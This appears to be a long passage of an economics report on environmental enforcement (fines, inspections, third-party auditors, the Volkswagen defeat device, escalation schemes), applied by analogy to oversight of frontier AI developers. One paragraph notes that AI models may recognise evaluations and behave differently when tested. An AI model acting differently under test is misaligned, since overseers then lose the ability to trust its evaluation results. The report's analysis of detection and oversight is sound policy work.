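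In the basic model, doubling a fine and doubling the chance of paying it have the same effect on the expected penalty. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested whether firms respond equally to both. They had usable monthly data from 406 of the 508 large chemical plants with federal water permits between 1995 and 2001. They counted only federal sanctions that cost the plant money, including fines, injunctions and compulsory environmental projects.

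One extension of Becker's model adds the satisfaction a manager takes in obeying the law. In this version, a stronger threat makes violation less attractive but also makes compliance less satisfying. Raising the chance of a fine from 5 to 10 percent adds only $50 to the expected penalty if the fine is $1,000, but $50,000 if the fine is $1 million. With the $1,000 fine, the lost satisfaction could outweigh the added deterrence, and pollution would rise.

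The estimates fit that pattern. Each figure below is the approximate change in a plant's discharges, relative to its permit, after a 10 percent increase in one part of the threat.

| What increases by 10 percent | Other part at its lowest | Other part at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of sanctions on other plants | +1.8% | −1.2% |
| Average size of sanctions on other plants | +0.1% (not significant) | −0.6% |
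| Frequency of sanctions on the plant itself | +0.4% (not significant) | −3.8% |
| Average size of sanctions on the plant itself | +1.1% | −0.5% |

Frequent small sanctions on other plants were therefore associated with more pollution, as were large but rare sanctions on the plant itself. Where sanctions were both large and frequent, increasing either their size or frequency reduced pollution, and frequency had the larger effect. A second explanation for the higher pollution, according to Earnhart and Friesen, is that managers may think the danger has passed once the regulator has punished someone else.

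This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Earnhart and Friesen estimated three versions of their model, and the two that used inspections to measure the chance of punishment showed no effect. They reasonably prefer the third, which counts actual sanctions, because inspections often lead to no penalty. But in a typical month, fewer than 3 percent of plants had been sanctioned in the past year. The model uses logarithms, which cannot handle zeros, so Earnhart and Friesen replaced each zero with a small positive number, and the results for weak enforcement depend heavily on that substitution. The basic model multiplies the size of a fine by its likelihood, which already implies that a large fine works better when it is also likely, but the claim that weak enforcement increases pollution needs better evidence.

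### Fines that grow by the day

China has tried a different way of making fines larger, charging persistent violators by the day. Its ordinary fines were so low that many firms found it cheaper to pay them than to run their pollution controls. Chongqing introduced daily fines in 2007 and Shenzhen in 2010, and the national law followed on 1 January 2015 (China Law & Practice, *PRC Environmental Protection Law (Revised)*, 2014).

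In the pilots described by Hu, Wang and Wu (2024) in *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, an inspector who found a violation imposed an ordinary one-time fine and told the firm to expect an unannounced return visit within 30 days. If the firm was still in violation at that visit, it owed the original fine multiplied by the number of days between the visits. A firm with a 10,000-yuan fine that was still polluting 20 days later owed another 200,000 yuan. The process repeated until the firm complied.

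Hu and colleagues compared 3,883 firms in the two cities and their neighbours, before and after the change. Firms that had been through the new system cut their discharges of organic waste by 63 percent and of sulphur dioxide by 30 percent. One-time fines on similar firms had no detectable effect. Using data on industrial firms from 2003 to 2012, Bu and Shi (2021) also found, in *The emission reduction effect of daily penalty policy on firms*, that daily fines reduced sulphur dioxide. Hu and colleagues found no change among firms in Ningxia, a region that wrote daily fines into its regulations but imposed none until 2015.

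Firms in the pilot cities that inspectors had not yet penalised carried on as before. In Chongqing, a firm's first violation still cost only the old one-time fine, so the daily rate gave it no reason to change until an inspector had caught it. In the paper-mill result, by contrast, neighbouring mills responded almost as much as the mill that was fined, because seeing that fine gave them reason to expect one for their own next violation.

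American law can count the days from the start of the violation. Hu and colleagues estimate from a calibrated model that this approach would have cut emissions in China three to five times as much, at a cost of about 0.1 percent of output. The simulation assumes that firms know their risk of inspection. The difference arises because counting from the start threatens firms that the regulator has not yet caught.

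### Firm size and ownership

The Chinese study is unusual in showing how different firms responded to the same penalty. Among firms with no affiliates outside the area, those with above-median sales installed treatment equipment and increased their sales, while smaller ones mostly cut production and polluted as much as before per unit of output. Firms with affiliates elsewhere moved production to them, and pollution there rose. A large company can therefore respond to a fine by complying or by moving the violation out of the regulator's reach.

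Other studies show which firms pollute more, but not which respond more to fines. In Shimshack and Ward's sample, smaller paper mills violated their permits more often than large ones. Earnhart and Friesen found weak evidence that chemical plants' discharges rose relative to their permit limits as the plants grew. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), reviewing earlier work, report a weak tendency for more profitable firms to have fewer violations. They also report that steel plants with the same owner tended to have similar compliance records, which suggests that decisions at headquarters matter. The most direct evidence on how size affects firms' response to enforcement is still the earlier finding that enforcement actions worked better on mills with larger parent companies.

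Ownership may matter more than size. Earnhart and Jacobson compared 728 private facilities with 1,787 government-owned ones, such as sewage works and public hospitals, in six American states from 1997 to 2016. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a summary of their results from the Institute for Policy & Social Research, reports that government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no significant change. The institute suggests that current sanctions may be too weak to alter private firms' behaviour.

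That finding is hard to reconcile with Gray and Shimshack (2011), *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, a review that found substantial deterrence both at the punished plant and at others. Private firms may have already adjusted to the general threat and so learned little from their own fines, as in the 2005 paper-mill study. Or they may have treated the penalty as a cost of business. These explanations have opposite implications for a regulator, and the summary does not show which is right.

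There is weak evidence of the same pattern in China. Jin, Han and Zhu (2026), in *Research on Synergistic Effect of Reducing Pollution and Carbon Emissions*, found that the 2015 law had a stronger effect on state-owned firms. But the law changed much besides daily fines, so the result cannot be attributed to the fines alone.

There is even less evidence on how a company's finances affect its response to fines. Earnhart and Friesen included stock-market ownership in their model partly because listed companies can raise capital more easily, and found no significant difference in discharges between listed and unlisted companies. But their method could detect a difference only at plants whose ownership changed during the study. None of these studies tested whether a company short of cash responds differently to a fine, or whether making a parent company liable for its subsidiary's fines changes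 the subsidiary's conduct.

### Applying the results to a rich firm in a race

None of these studies covers a firm racing its rivals to release a new product. The mills were mature businesses with steady output, and a violation saved them a little maintenance or let them produce slightly more that month. A $48,000 fine was substantial compared with that gain. The mills were also already complying in about 98 percent of months.

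Suppose a mill thinks it has a 5 percent chance of paying a $48,000 fine for a violation, and raises its estimate to 30 percent after the regulator fines a neighbour. Its expected penalty rises from $2,400 to $14,400, so violations worth between those two amounts stop being profitable. The same change in estimate would not deter an AI developer that faced a $48,000 fine and stood to gain $100 million from a violation. If the fine were $500 million, the developer's expected penalty would rise from $25 million to $150 million, and the violation would stop being profitable. A fine on one company can therefore deter a rich rival, but only if the amount is large enough relative to what the rival would gain from a violation.

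Ordinary pollution penalties are far below that level. The largest fine on any of the 217 mills was $600,000. EPA (2026) reports $652 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025, or about $307,000 per concluded case. The two-thirds fall in violations at paper mills therefore doesn't indicate how a frontier developer would respond to a fine of similar size. A small fine could even backfire if developers took it as a sign that the regulator was weak, which is one possible explanation for the chemical-plant results.

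The small number of frontier developers may be less of an obstacle to general deterrence than it seems. The 217 mills were spread over 23 jurisdictions, or about nine in each, and only mills under the same regulator were assumed to learn from a fine. A handful of AI companies under one regulator would be a group of similar size. But AI companies don't file monthly reports as the mills did, and any of those reports could reveal a violation and give the regulator a chance to show whether it was serious about enforcement.

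China's experience is a warning about rules that excuse the first violation. A factory pollutes every day, so a penalty that begins after the first inspection can still prevent most of the damage. But a developer that releases a model without a required safety test may need to break the rule only once to gain a lead over its competitors, and there may be nothing left to correct when the regulator returns.

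Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that threatening firms that rarely violate costs a regulator little, because it seldom has to penalize them. Deterring a firm that keeps violating and paying is more expensive, because the regulator has to bear the cost of imposing one penalty after another to keep its threat credible. The paper mills were cheap to deter partly because nearly all of them were already obeying the law.

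## Inspections and the chance of being caught

A regulator can make violations less profitable without raising the fine by catching more violators. An inspection raises p, the chance of paying the fine, for the inspected firm, and it may also raise the chance that other firms expect. How much inspections raise p depends on how often the regulator visits, which firms it picks, how much warning it gives, and how thoroughly its inspectors look. Official statistics tend to cover only the number of visits. For example, EPA's total of 8,300 inspections in a year doesn't show whether inspectors went to the right plants or would have noticed a violation there.

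### Why doubling the visits can achieve little

Suppose a violation lasts all year, and an inspector who visits has a chance d of spotting it. If each visit gives a fresh chance, the probability that at least one of n visits finds the violation is

1 − (1 − d)^n

Suppose a violation earns a firm $1 million and the regulator fines the firm $3 million for each violation it finds. If an inspector has a 10 percent chance of detecting the violation on each visit, the expected penalty with one visit a year is $300,000. A second visit raises the chance of detection to 19 percent and the expected penalty to $570,000, so the firm still expects to gain $430,000 by breaking the rule. With a single visit from an inspector who detects 60 percent of violations, the expected penalty would be $1.8 million, and the firm would comply. The less thorough inspector would need four visits a year to deter the firm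 and nine to match the other inspector's single visit.

Even that overstates the value of repeat visits. An inspector who misses a violation because the firm has hidden it, or because the standard check doesn't cover it, will probably miss it again. Suppose one violation in ten is obvious to anyone who walks through the plant, and the standard check can't reveal the other nine. The first visit still finds 10 percent of violations, but later visits find no others.

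### Which plants to visit

A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested the effect of more frequent inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of plants. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received the extra visits and 479 did not. Each plant in the first group was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, so it could expect about three over the year. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

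Compliance rose only slightly, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to poor targeting of the extra inspections. When the regulator was free to choose, it concentrated on the plants it suspected. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators. Gujarat's regulator also keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a visit that finds a small excess has little consequence for the plant.

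Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimate that visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on how well the model captures the regulator's choices. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

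There is still a case for making some visits at random. A regulator that only visits suspects learns nothing about the other firms, and a firm that works out how the regulator chooses can avoid looking suspicious. Discretion also makes it easier for officials to spare their friends. In Gujarat the benefits of discretion seem to have outweighed these drawbacks.

### What firms leave out of their own reports

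Visits are expensive, so regulators rely heavily on what firms report about themselves. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) measured how much those reports omit. In 2007, Norway's environmental agency began to enforce its rules on hazardous substances in goods such as toys, electronics and building products imported from Asia. The agency had a list of about 2,000 importers but knew little about which were breaking the rules. It sorted them by type and size, put each group in random order, and audited from the top. An official visited some firms and filled in a form on their compliance. Other firms filled in the same form themselves and mailed it in.

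The agency carried out 114 visits and 420 self-audits over three years. Officials found at least one violation at 54 percent of the firms they visited, but only 30 percent of the self-audits revealed one. Firms were assigned to visits or self-audits at random, so the true violation rates should have been about equal, and the self-audits missed about 44 percent of the firms that a visit would have exposed. (Telle writes that self-audits detected violations in 80 percent fewer firms, but by these figures visits detected them in 80 percent more.) Some of these firms may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied. The agency also didn't record how serious the violations were.

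Audits improved later conduct. Among firms that had not been audited in the previous year, 41 percent were in violation, compared with 26 percent of those that had. The violation rate fell by 28 percentage points after a visit but by only 12 after a self-audit.

The threat of more audits, on the other hand, had no detectable effect. Before the programme began, the agency sent a random group of importers a letter saying that it would audit more firms and might report serious violations to the police. Auditors later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that received the letter and 33 percent of those that didn't. That difference is not statistically significant, and it shrinks to two percentage points when Telle controls for the year and the type of firm.

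In the basic model, the letter should have reduced violations by raising the firms' estimate of p. Telle suggests that it failed because firms had little reason to fix violations before an audit. The Norwegian agency normally sends a violator a warning and a deadline, and punishes it only if it ignores them. The threat was also weak because there were only about 50 visits a year among 2,000 importers, which gave the average firm about a 2.5 percent chance of being inspected. The paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study had stronger evidence that they could be punished, because they had just seen another mill pay a fine.

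### Days when nobody is measuring

Advance notice can make an inspection nearly worthless. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used American air monitors for an unusually clear test of this. EPA uses readings from local monitoring sites to judge whether counties meet its limits on particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust. Many sites collect particles on filters that staff have to change and analyse by hand. To save money, EPA lets some of these sites measure only every sixth day, and it publishes each year's calendar in advance.

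Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013, which estimate particle levels from how much sunlight the particles block, to see what happened on the other five days. The air around these sites contained 1.6 percent less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days. Sites that measured every day had no such gap, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

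The average gap is small, about the difference between a weekday and a weekend. But it rose above 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had been clean. An area that fails to meet the limit faces tighter permits for its factories and can lose highway funding. Local governments seem to have helped coordinate the reductions. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, asking people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

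A random schedule could include the same number of measurement days without making them predictable, though it would be harder to administer. Daily measurement would eliminate the problem. By EPA's 1993 estimates, it would cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, or $12 million more a year for the roughly 600 sites.

Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American environmental monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for an explanation whenever data are missing.

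Continuous measurement can also help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China introduced real-time air monitors, local authorities took more action against firms and chose their targets better, and total pollution fell.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many regulators leave inspection to private auditors. In Gujarat, the more polluting plants must submit an audit every year, based on three visits of about a day each. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors. The penalties for cheating looked severe on paper, since the state could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the readings usually cost to take, so auditors presumably made up some of the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly read them.

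Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system at a random half of 473 plants. It made four changes:

- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
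- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing its visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely put a plant below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut that share by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with honest ones. The plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Fines had not gone up, so the plants presumably acted because they expected the regulator to start receiving accurate reports and acting on them.

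Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. IGC, a research centre that funded the work, reports on its page *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* that the regulator adopted most of the package in January 2015, including random assignment and back-checks.

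The two Gujarat experiments together suggest that accurate reports are a better investment than extra visits, although neither compared the two directly.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because the company knew exactly what the tests involved. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish the conditions so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. Publication also allows a manufacturer to write software that recognises the test.

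Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the software ran the full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016.

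Routine checks did not find Volkswagen's defeat devices. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two checks that follow the initial certification: manufacturers test some of their own cars after production, and EPA tests a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory. EPA could have tested a few thousand vehicles the same way and still found nothing, because the chance that each test would detect the device (d) was close to zero.

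Researchers outside the government made the discovery, partly by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had noticed that European diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It suspected that Europe's tests were too weak, and hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three European models in the United States. They fitted a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with sensors and drove them between Southern California and Seattle. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that on the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times.

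The road tests measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. The BMW's emissions averaged at or below the limit, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could comply in ordinary driving. The university team published its results in May 2014, but EPA didn't formally accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. In between, the company blamed a software fault and offered to recall the cars.

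The threat of a large fine had not prevented this. EPA said it could seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in its first notice. Manufacturers also knew that the agency punished this kind of cheating, since makers of truck engines had paid more than $1 billion to settle similar charges in 1998. But suppose cheating was worth $1,000 per car to Volkswagen. The company would then expect to profit, even with the maximum fine, if it thought its chance of being fined was below 2.7 percent. An executive who knew that the official tests couldn't detect the software might well have believed the chance was that low.

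Inspectors can also examine the software itself. Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search 926 versions of the engine software for Volkswagen's defeat-device code, and it flagged 406 versions as potentially containing the code. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA added screening for such devices to its checks.

### What an inspector could see at an AI company

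Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI developers, so these results apply to them only by analogy. Since no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is, an inspector would mainly check whether the developer has filed its reports, kept its records and protected its models as the law requires.

| Possible violation | What the inspector would check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safety report | Models in use against reports filed | Mostly public information, plus a list of models the company uses only internally |
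| Undisclosed incident | Incident logs and messages against complaints from users and suppliers | Company records and private interviews with staff |
| Unmet security commitment | Who can open the files that hold a model, and whether a hired team can break in | Supervised access to the company's systems |
| Undeclared training run above a computing threshold | Chip counts, job logs, electricity use and cloud invoices | Data-centre records from the company and its suppliers |

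The chance of detection would vary widely by violation. An inspector would almost certainly notice a missing report on a public model. An undisclosed incident is much harder to find because the company may be the only one that knows it happened, as DuPont was with its tests of workers' babies. Private interviews matter most for finding these incidents.

Computing use is easier to estimate from outside. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity the run uses, times its length in seconds. With 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of capacity, a run reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days. If a company says that its only large run took 10^25 operations, those chips would have finished it in less than six days, and the inspector can ask what they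 were doing the rest of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, since the same chips also serve customers. A company might also split one run into several and declare none of them, so the rule has to define which runs are counted together.

The inspector could also repeat some of the developer's safety tests on the same version of the model, as the technical agency did with the readings in Gujarat. That would expose invented results, but it wouldn't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Recent models show signs of recognising evaluations, according to system cards, the documents developers publish about testing their own models.

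The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to detect emissions tests, whereas an AI model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it. But an AI developer that would rather absorb a penalty than delay a launch faces a similar temptation, because its official results look better if it leaves the problem alone. The closest equivalent to a road test would be to examine samples of the model's ordinary work, with customers' details removed, or to disguise tests as ordinary work.

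### How often to look

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator can visit all of them. It still has to choose which models, data centres and teams to examine within each company.

How often inspectors should visit depends on whether a violation leaves a record. If a developer has to keep its test results and skips a test, an inspector can still discover the gap a year later. More frequent visits would do little to raise the chance of being caught (p), but they would bring the penalty forward and could catch the omission while it still matters. If a company replaces its main model every three months, then by the time of an annual inspection, three of the year's four models will be out of date and the company will have collected most of the gain from releasing them early.

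A lapse in security may leave no trace, so inspectors may have to visit during the lapse to catch it. If a company drops a promised safeguard for 30 days, one visit on a random day of the year has an 8 percent chance of falling within the lapse. One random visit per quarter raises the chance to about a third, and one per month raises it to at least 75 percent. Automatic logs that the company can't alter would be better still because they would leave no days unmonitored, which is also why Zou found no gap at sites with daily measurements.

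Inspecting before each major release makes sense because that is when a company in a race gains most from cutting corners. The American counties cleaned up for monitoring mainly when they were close to the limit. A developer under pressure could likewise prepare for a scheduled visit, so the regulator also needs some unannounced ones.

Frequent expert visits don't guarantee deterrence. Telle cites a 1989 study by Feinstein that detected no effect of safety audits on the later conduct of American nuclear power plants. Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than paper mills do, since it has few sites and a small risk of very large harm.

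A regulator without enough technical staff may turn to private auditors. If developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will recreate Gujarat's old system. Random assignment would work less well with only three or four qualified auditors, because each might hope for other work from the developer later. The minimum-fine formula applies to auditors too. With a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who could keep a $1 million client by softening a report must stand to lose at least $5 million, even if a back-check always detects the softening.

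### The cost of letting inspectors in

Intrusive access puts an AI developer's trade secrets at risk. A frontier model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If the weights are worth $2 billion and giving the regulator a copy adds a 1 percent chance of theft each year, the expected loss is $20 million a year, not counting any harm the thief might do. Inspectors also learn how a company trains its models, and may later go to work for a rival.

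Inspectors can avoid most of this harm by working on the company's own machines, under supervision, and taking nothing away. They don't need a copy of the weights to detect any of the four violations in the table. The objection is stronger for repeated safety tests, which need access to the model itself, and for examining customers' conversations, which puts the customers' privacy at risk.

A company could also use security as an excuse to keep inspectors out. If the fine for refusing a visit is $1 million and the visit would probably lead to a $100 million fine, a company that absorbs penalties will refuse. The penalty for obstruction therefore has to be at least as large as the one the company hopes to escape. Under Gujarat's rules, for example, a plant that fails to submit an audit can lose its water and electricity.

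Too much secrecy also makes violations harder to find. A member of the West Virginia team told Scientific American that carmakers negotiate confidentially with EPA for approval of special emission-control software. Outside researchers could study Volkswagen's engine software in detail partly because car enthusiasts had been trading the manufacturer's documentation online. The researchers could also buy or borrow the cars and drive them anywhere. Outsiders have no such access to an AI model that a company uses only internally.

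## Harsher treatment of repeat violators

A regulator that can afford few inspections and impose only modest fines may reserve them for firms it has already caught violating the rules. This practice, called escalation, gives firms an added reason to comply, because compliance can keep them out of the closely watched group or get them out of it. But escalation works mainly by threatening future consequences, and a company racing its competitors may care mostly about the next few months.

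### The Harrington paradox

The theory of escalation began as an attempt to explain why firms comply with regulations that are weakly enforced. According to Heyes and Rickman in *Regulatory dealing*, EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty for those it does pursue is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply much of the time. The basic model predicts that most of them would violate. Economists call this mismatch the Harrington paradox, after Harrington (1988), who offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*.

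The paradox may be partly an illusion. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, looked at Norway, where inspectors visit firms less than once a year and seldom fine the violators they find, yet serious violations seem rare. The puzzle largely went away once they separated minor violations from serious ones. Serious violations, for which the authorities credibly threatened harsh punishment, were less common than minor ones, which they treated leniently, and this is roughly what the basic model predicts. Minor violations were common. Nyborg and Telle concluded that the paradox is a hypothesis, not an established fact.

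A larger test comes from the EU's carbon market, where each plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. In *Policing carbon markets*, Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023) studied more than 12,000 installations under 31 national regulators. By the official figures, 98.8 percent of installations complied in an average year after 2005. The violations should have brought in at least €13 billion in fines, but Calel and colleagues could verify only €2.1 billion. Together, the size of the fine and the probability of enforcement explained 12 percent of the variation in non-compliance.

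They also report a strong correlation (−0.81) between the probability of enforcement and the rate of non-compliance. Some of that correlation arises because they set the probability of enforcement at one where every plant complied and the regulator took no action, so it supports the basic model less than it appears to.

Escalation can't explain the high compliance in this market, because the law sets the same fine per missing allowance for a tenth offence as for a first. A simpler explanation is that firms gained little by violating. Regulators gave most allowances away in the early years, and total emissions through 2020 came to less than 95 percent of the allowances available. A plant that missed the deadline still owed the missing allowances the next year, so it gained only a delay. If an allowance costs €20 and the firm earns 10 percent a year, a year's delay is worth €2 per tonne. Risking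 a €100 fine for that is worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is below 2 percent. In many countries the chance does seem to have been zero, so the small gain doesn't fully explain the compliance. Still, the 98.8 percent compliance figure is weak evidence about what a company would do if complying meant losing a lead over its rivals.

### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's explanation was that firms look beyond the immediate fine. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects group 1 and punishes violators there lightly, mainly by moving them to group 2, where inspections are frequent and fines are higher. A firm in group 2 can return to group 1 if an inspector finds it complying.

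Suppose compliance costs a firm 10 per period. In group 1, an inspector catches a violator with probability 0.1, and the violator pays nothing but moves to group 2. In group 2, the inspection probability is 0.4. An inspector there fines a violator 20 and returns a complying firm to group 1. The expected fine in group 2 is therefore 8, which is less than the cost of complying. A firm that considered only the current period would violate in both groups.

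Now let the firm value a cost one period away at 0.9 of the same cost today. This number is its discount factor. Suppose it violates in group 1 and complies in group 2, and let V₁ and V₂ be the present value of all its costs, starting from each group:

V₁ = 0.9 × (0.9V₁ + 0.1V₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.6V₂ + 0.4V₁)

The solution is V₁ ≈ 16.4 and V₂ ≈ 34.5. If the firm instead violates once in group 2 and complies from then on, it expects to pay 8 now and stays in group 2 next period, for a total expected cost of 8 + 0.9 × 34.5 ≈ 39.1. This is more than 34.5, so the firm complies. Violating would save it 2 today but give up a 40 percent chance of returning to group 1, worth about 6.5.

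Harrington called this effect leverage. With a discount factor of 0.9, an expected fine of 8 is enough to make a firm in group 2 comply even if compliance costs it as much as 23.

The model explains low fines better than high compliance. The firm in the example never pays a fine because it violates only in group 1, where there is no fine. But it spends 80 percent of its time in that group, so it is in violation 80 percent of the time. The regulator still gets more compliance than it would by spreading the same inspections evenly. It inspects the firm in 16 percent of periods on average, and if it spread those inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 3.2, too low for the firm ever to comply.

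Raymond (1999) pointed out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs, and may not hold without them.

### A firm that looks only months ahead

If the firm's discount factor is 0.3, complying in group 2 costs about 12.3 in present value and one violation costs about 11.7, so the firm violates. The two costs are equal at a discount factor of 0.4. The last column of the table gives the smallest group 2 fine that would make the firm comply there.

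| Discount factor | Cost of complying in group 2 | Cost of one violation, then complying | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 25 |

Escalation cuts the necessary fine by about two-thirds for the patient firm, from 25 to 8.6, but by only 14 percent for the impatient one.

A firm's discount factor reflects both interest and the chance that a future penalty will still matter to the firm. A developer might expect that within a year it will have won the race, run out of money, or come under a different law. If it sees a one-in-three chance that its record will still matter in a year, and applies a discount factor of 0.9 to money, its combined factor is 0.3. A yearly factor that low would be implausible if it reflected only interest, since it would imply a return of more than 200 percent.

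The regulator can offset some of this by shortening the period. A firm with a discount factor of 0.3 per year has a discount factor of about 0.74 per quarter. If the regulator ran the same scheme quarterly, with the same inspection probabilities each quarter and a quarter of the money at stake each time, the firm would comply in group 2. This requires four times as many inspections, which is feasible with a handful of developers but was not with thousands of factories.

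### How people behave in the two groups

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 students play the role of firms for money. Firms in group 1 faced a 0.2 probability of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in group 2 faced a 0.5 probability and a fine of 300. After each round there was a 90 percent chance of another, which gave players a reason to apply a discount factor of 0.9 to future earnings. They varied the cost of complying and the chance that a group 2 firm would return to group 1 if an inspection found it compliant.

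In the clearest test of leverage, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in group 2 was 150. When players in group 2 who were inspected and found compliant had a 90 percent chance of leaving the group, the model predicted no violations there, but players violated 37 percent of the time. When that chance was 10 percent, the model predicted that everyone would violate, but the rate was only 49 percent. Leverage therefore reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicted. Players tended to choose the more profitable option but made mistakes, especially when the two options were close in value. Risk aversion did not explain the results.

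A regulator should therefore set the penalty somewhat above the minimum that would be sufficient in theory. It also has to let firms leave group 2 by complying. In the worked example, even the patient firm would violate in group 2 if an inspected complier had only a 10 percent chance of leaving. Greenberg's 1984 proposal instead included a third group for habitual offenders, which firms could never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can cut violations dramatically in theory, but that every firm eventually ends up in the third group if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse firms that complied.

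### High priority violators

EPA's version of group 2 is high priority violator status, a label for plants with serious or repeated violations of the Clean Air Act. Some violations, such as building without a required permit, lead to the label more or less automatically. In other cases the regulator has to make a judgement, for example about whether a plant is a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". The label brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. A plant keeps the label until it has resolved all its violations, including minor ones that would not have led to the label by themselves. EPA narrowed the criteria in 2014.

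*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. It begins with a large oil refinery in Texas where, in 2011, a valve was wrongly closed during work to make the plant more efficient. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other organic compounds, and the plant became a high priority violator. The next year it had another small release, like earlier ones, but this time the fine was double. The extra scrutiny continued through several more releases until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and it lost the label in 2013.

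The data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. About 96 percent of the quarterly observations show a plant in compliance, and only 4 percent of plants were ever high priority violators. Blundell and colleagues (2019), in a working paper, give the quarterly averages:

| Status | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a large investment in pollution control |
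|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

High priority violators paid about 13 times as much in fines as regular violators, while their pollution did only 1.7 times as much damage. Worse violations could therefore explain part of the rise in fines, but probably not all of it.

These averages don't show what would happen under different fines, so Blundell and colleagues built a model. Each quarter, a plant that is out of compliance decides whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now but will probably improve the plant's status, while a plant that waits can expect more inspections and fines. Three months after investing, half of high priority violators were back in compliance and a quarter still had the label. The researchers used the timing of plants'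 investments to infer how costly plants found investments, inspections, fines and the label. They then simulated how the same plants would respond to other fines.

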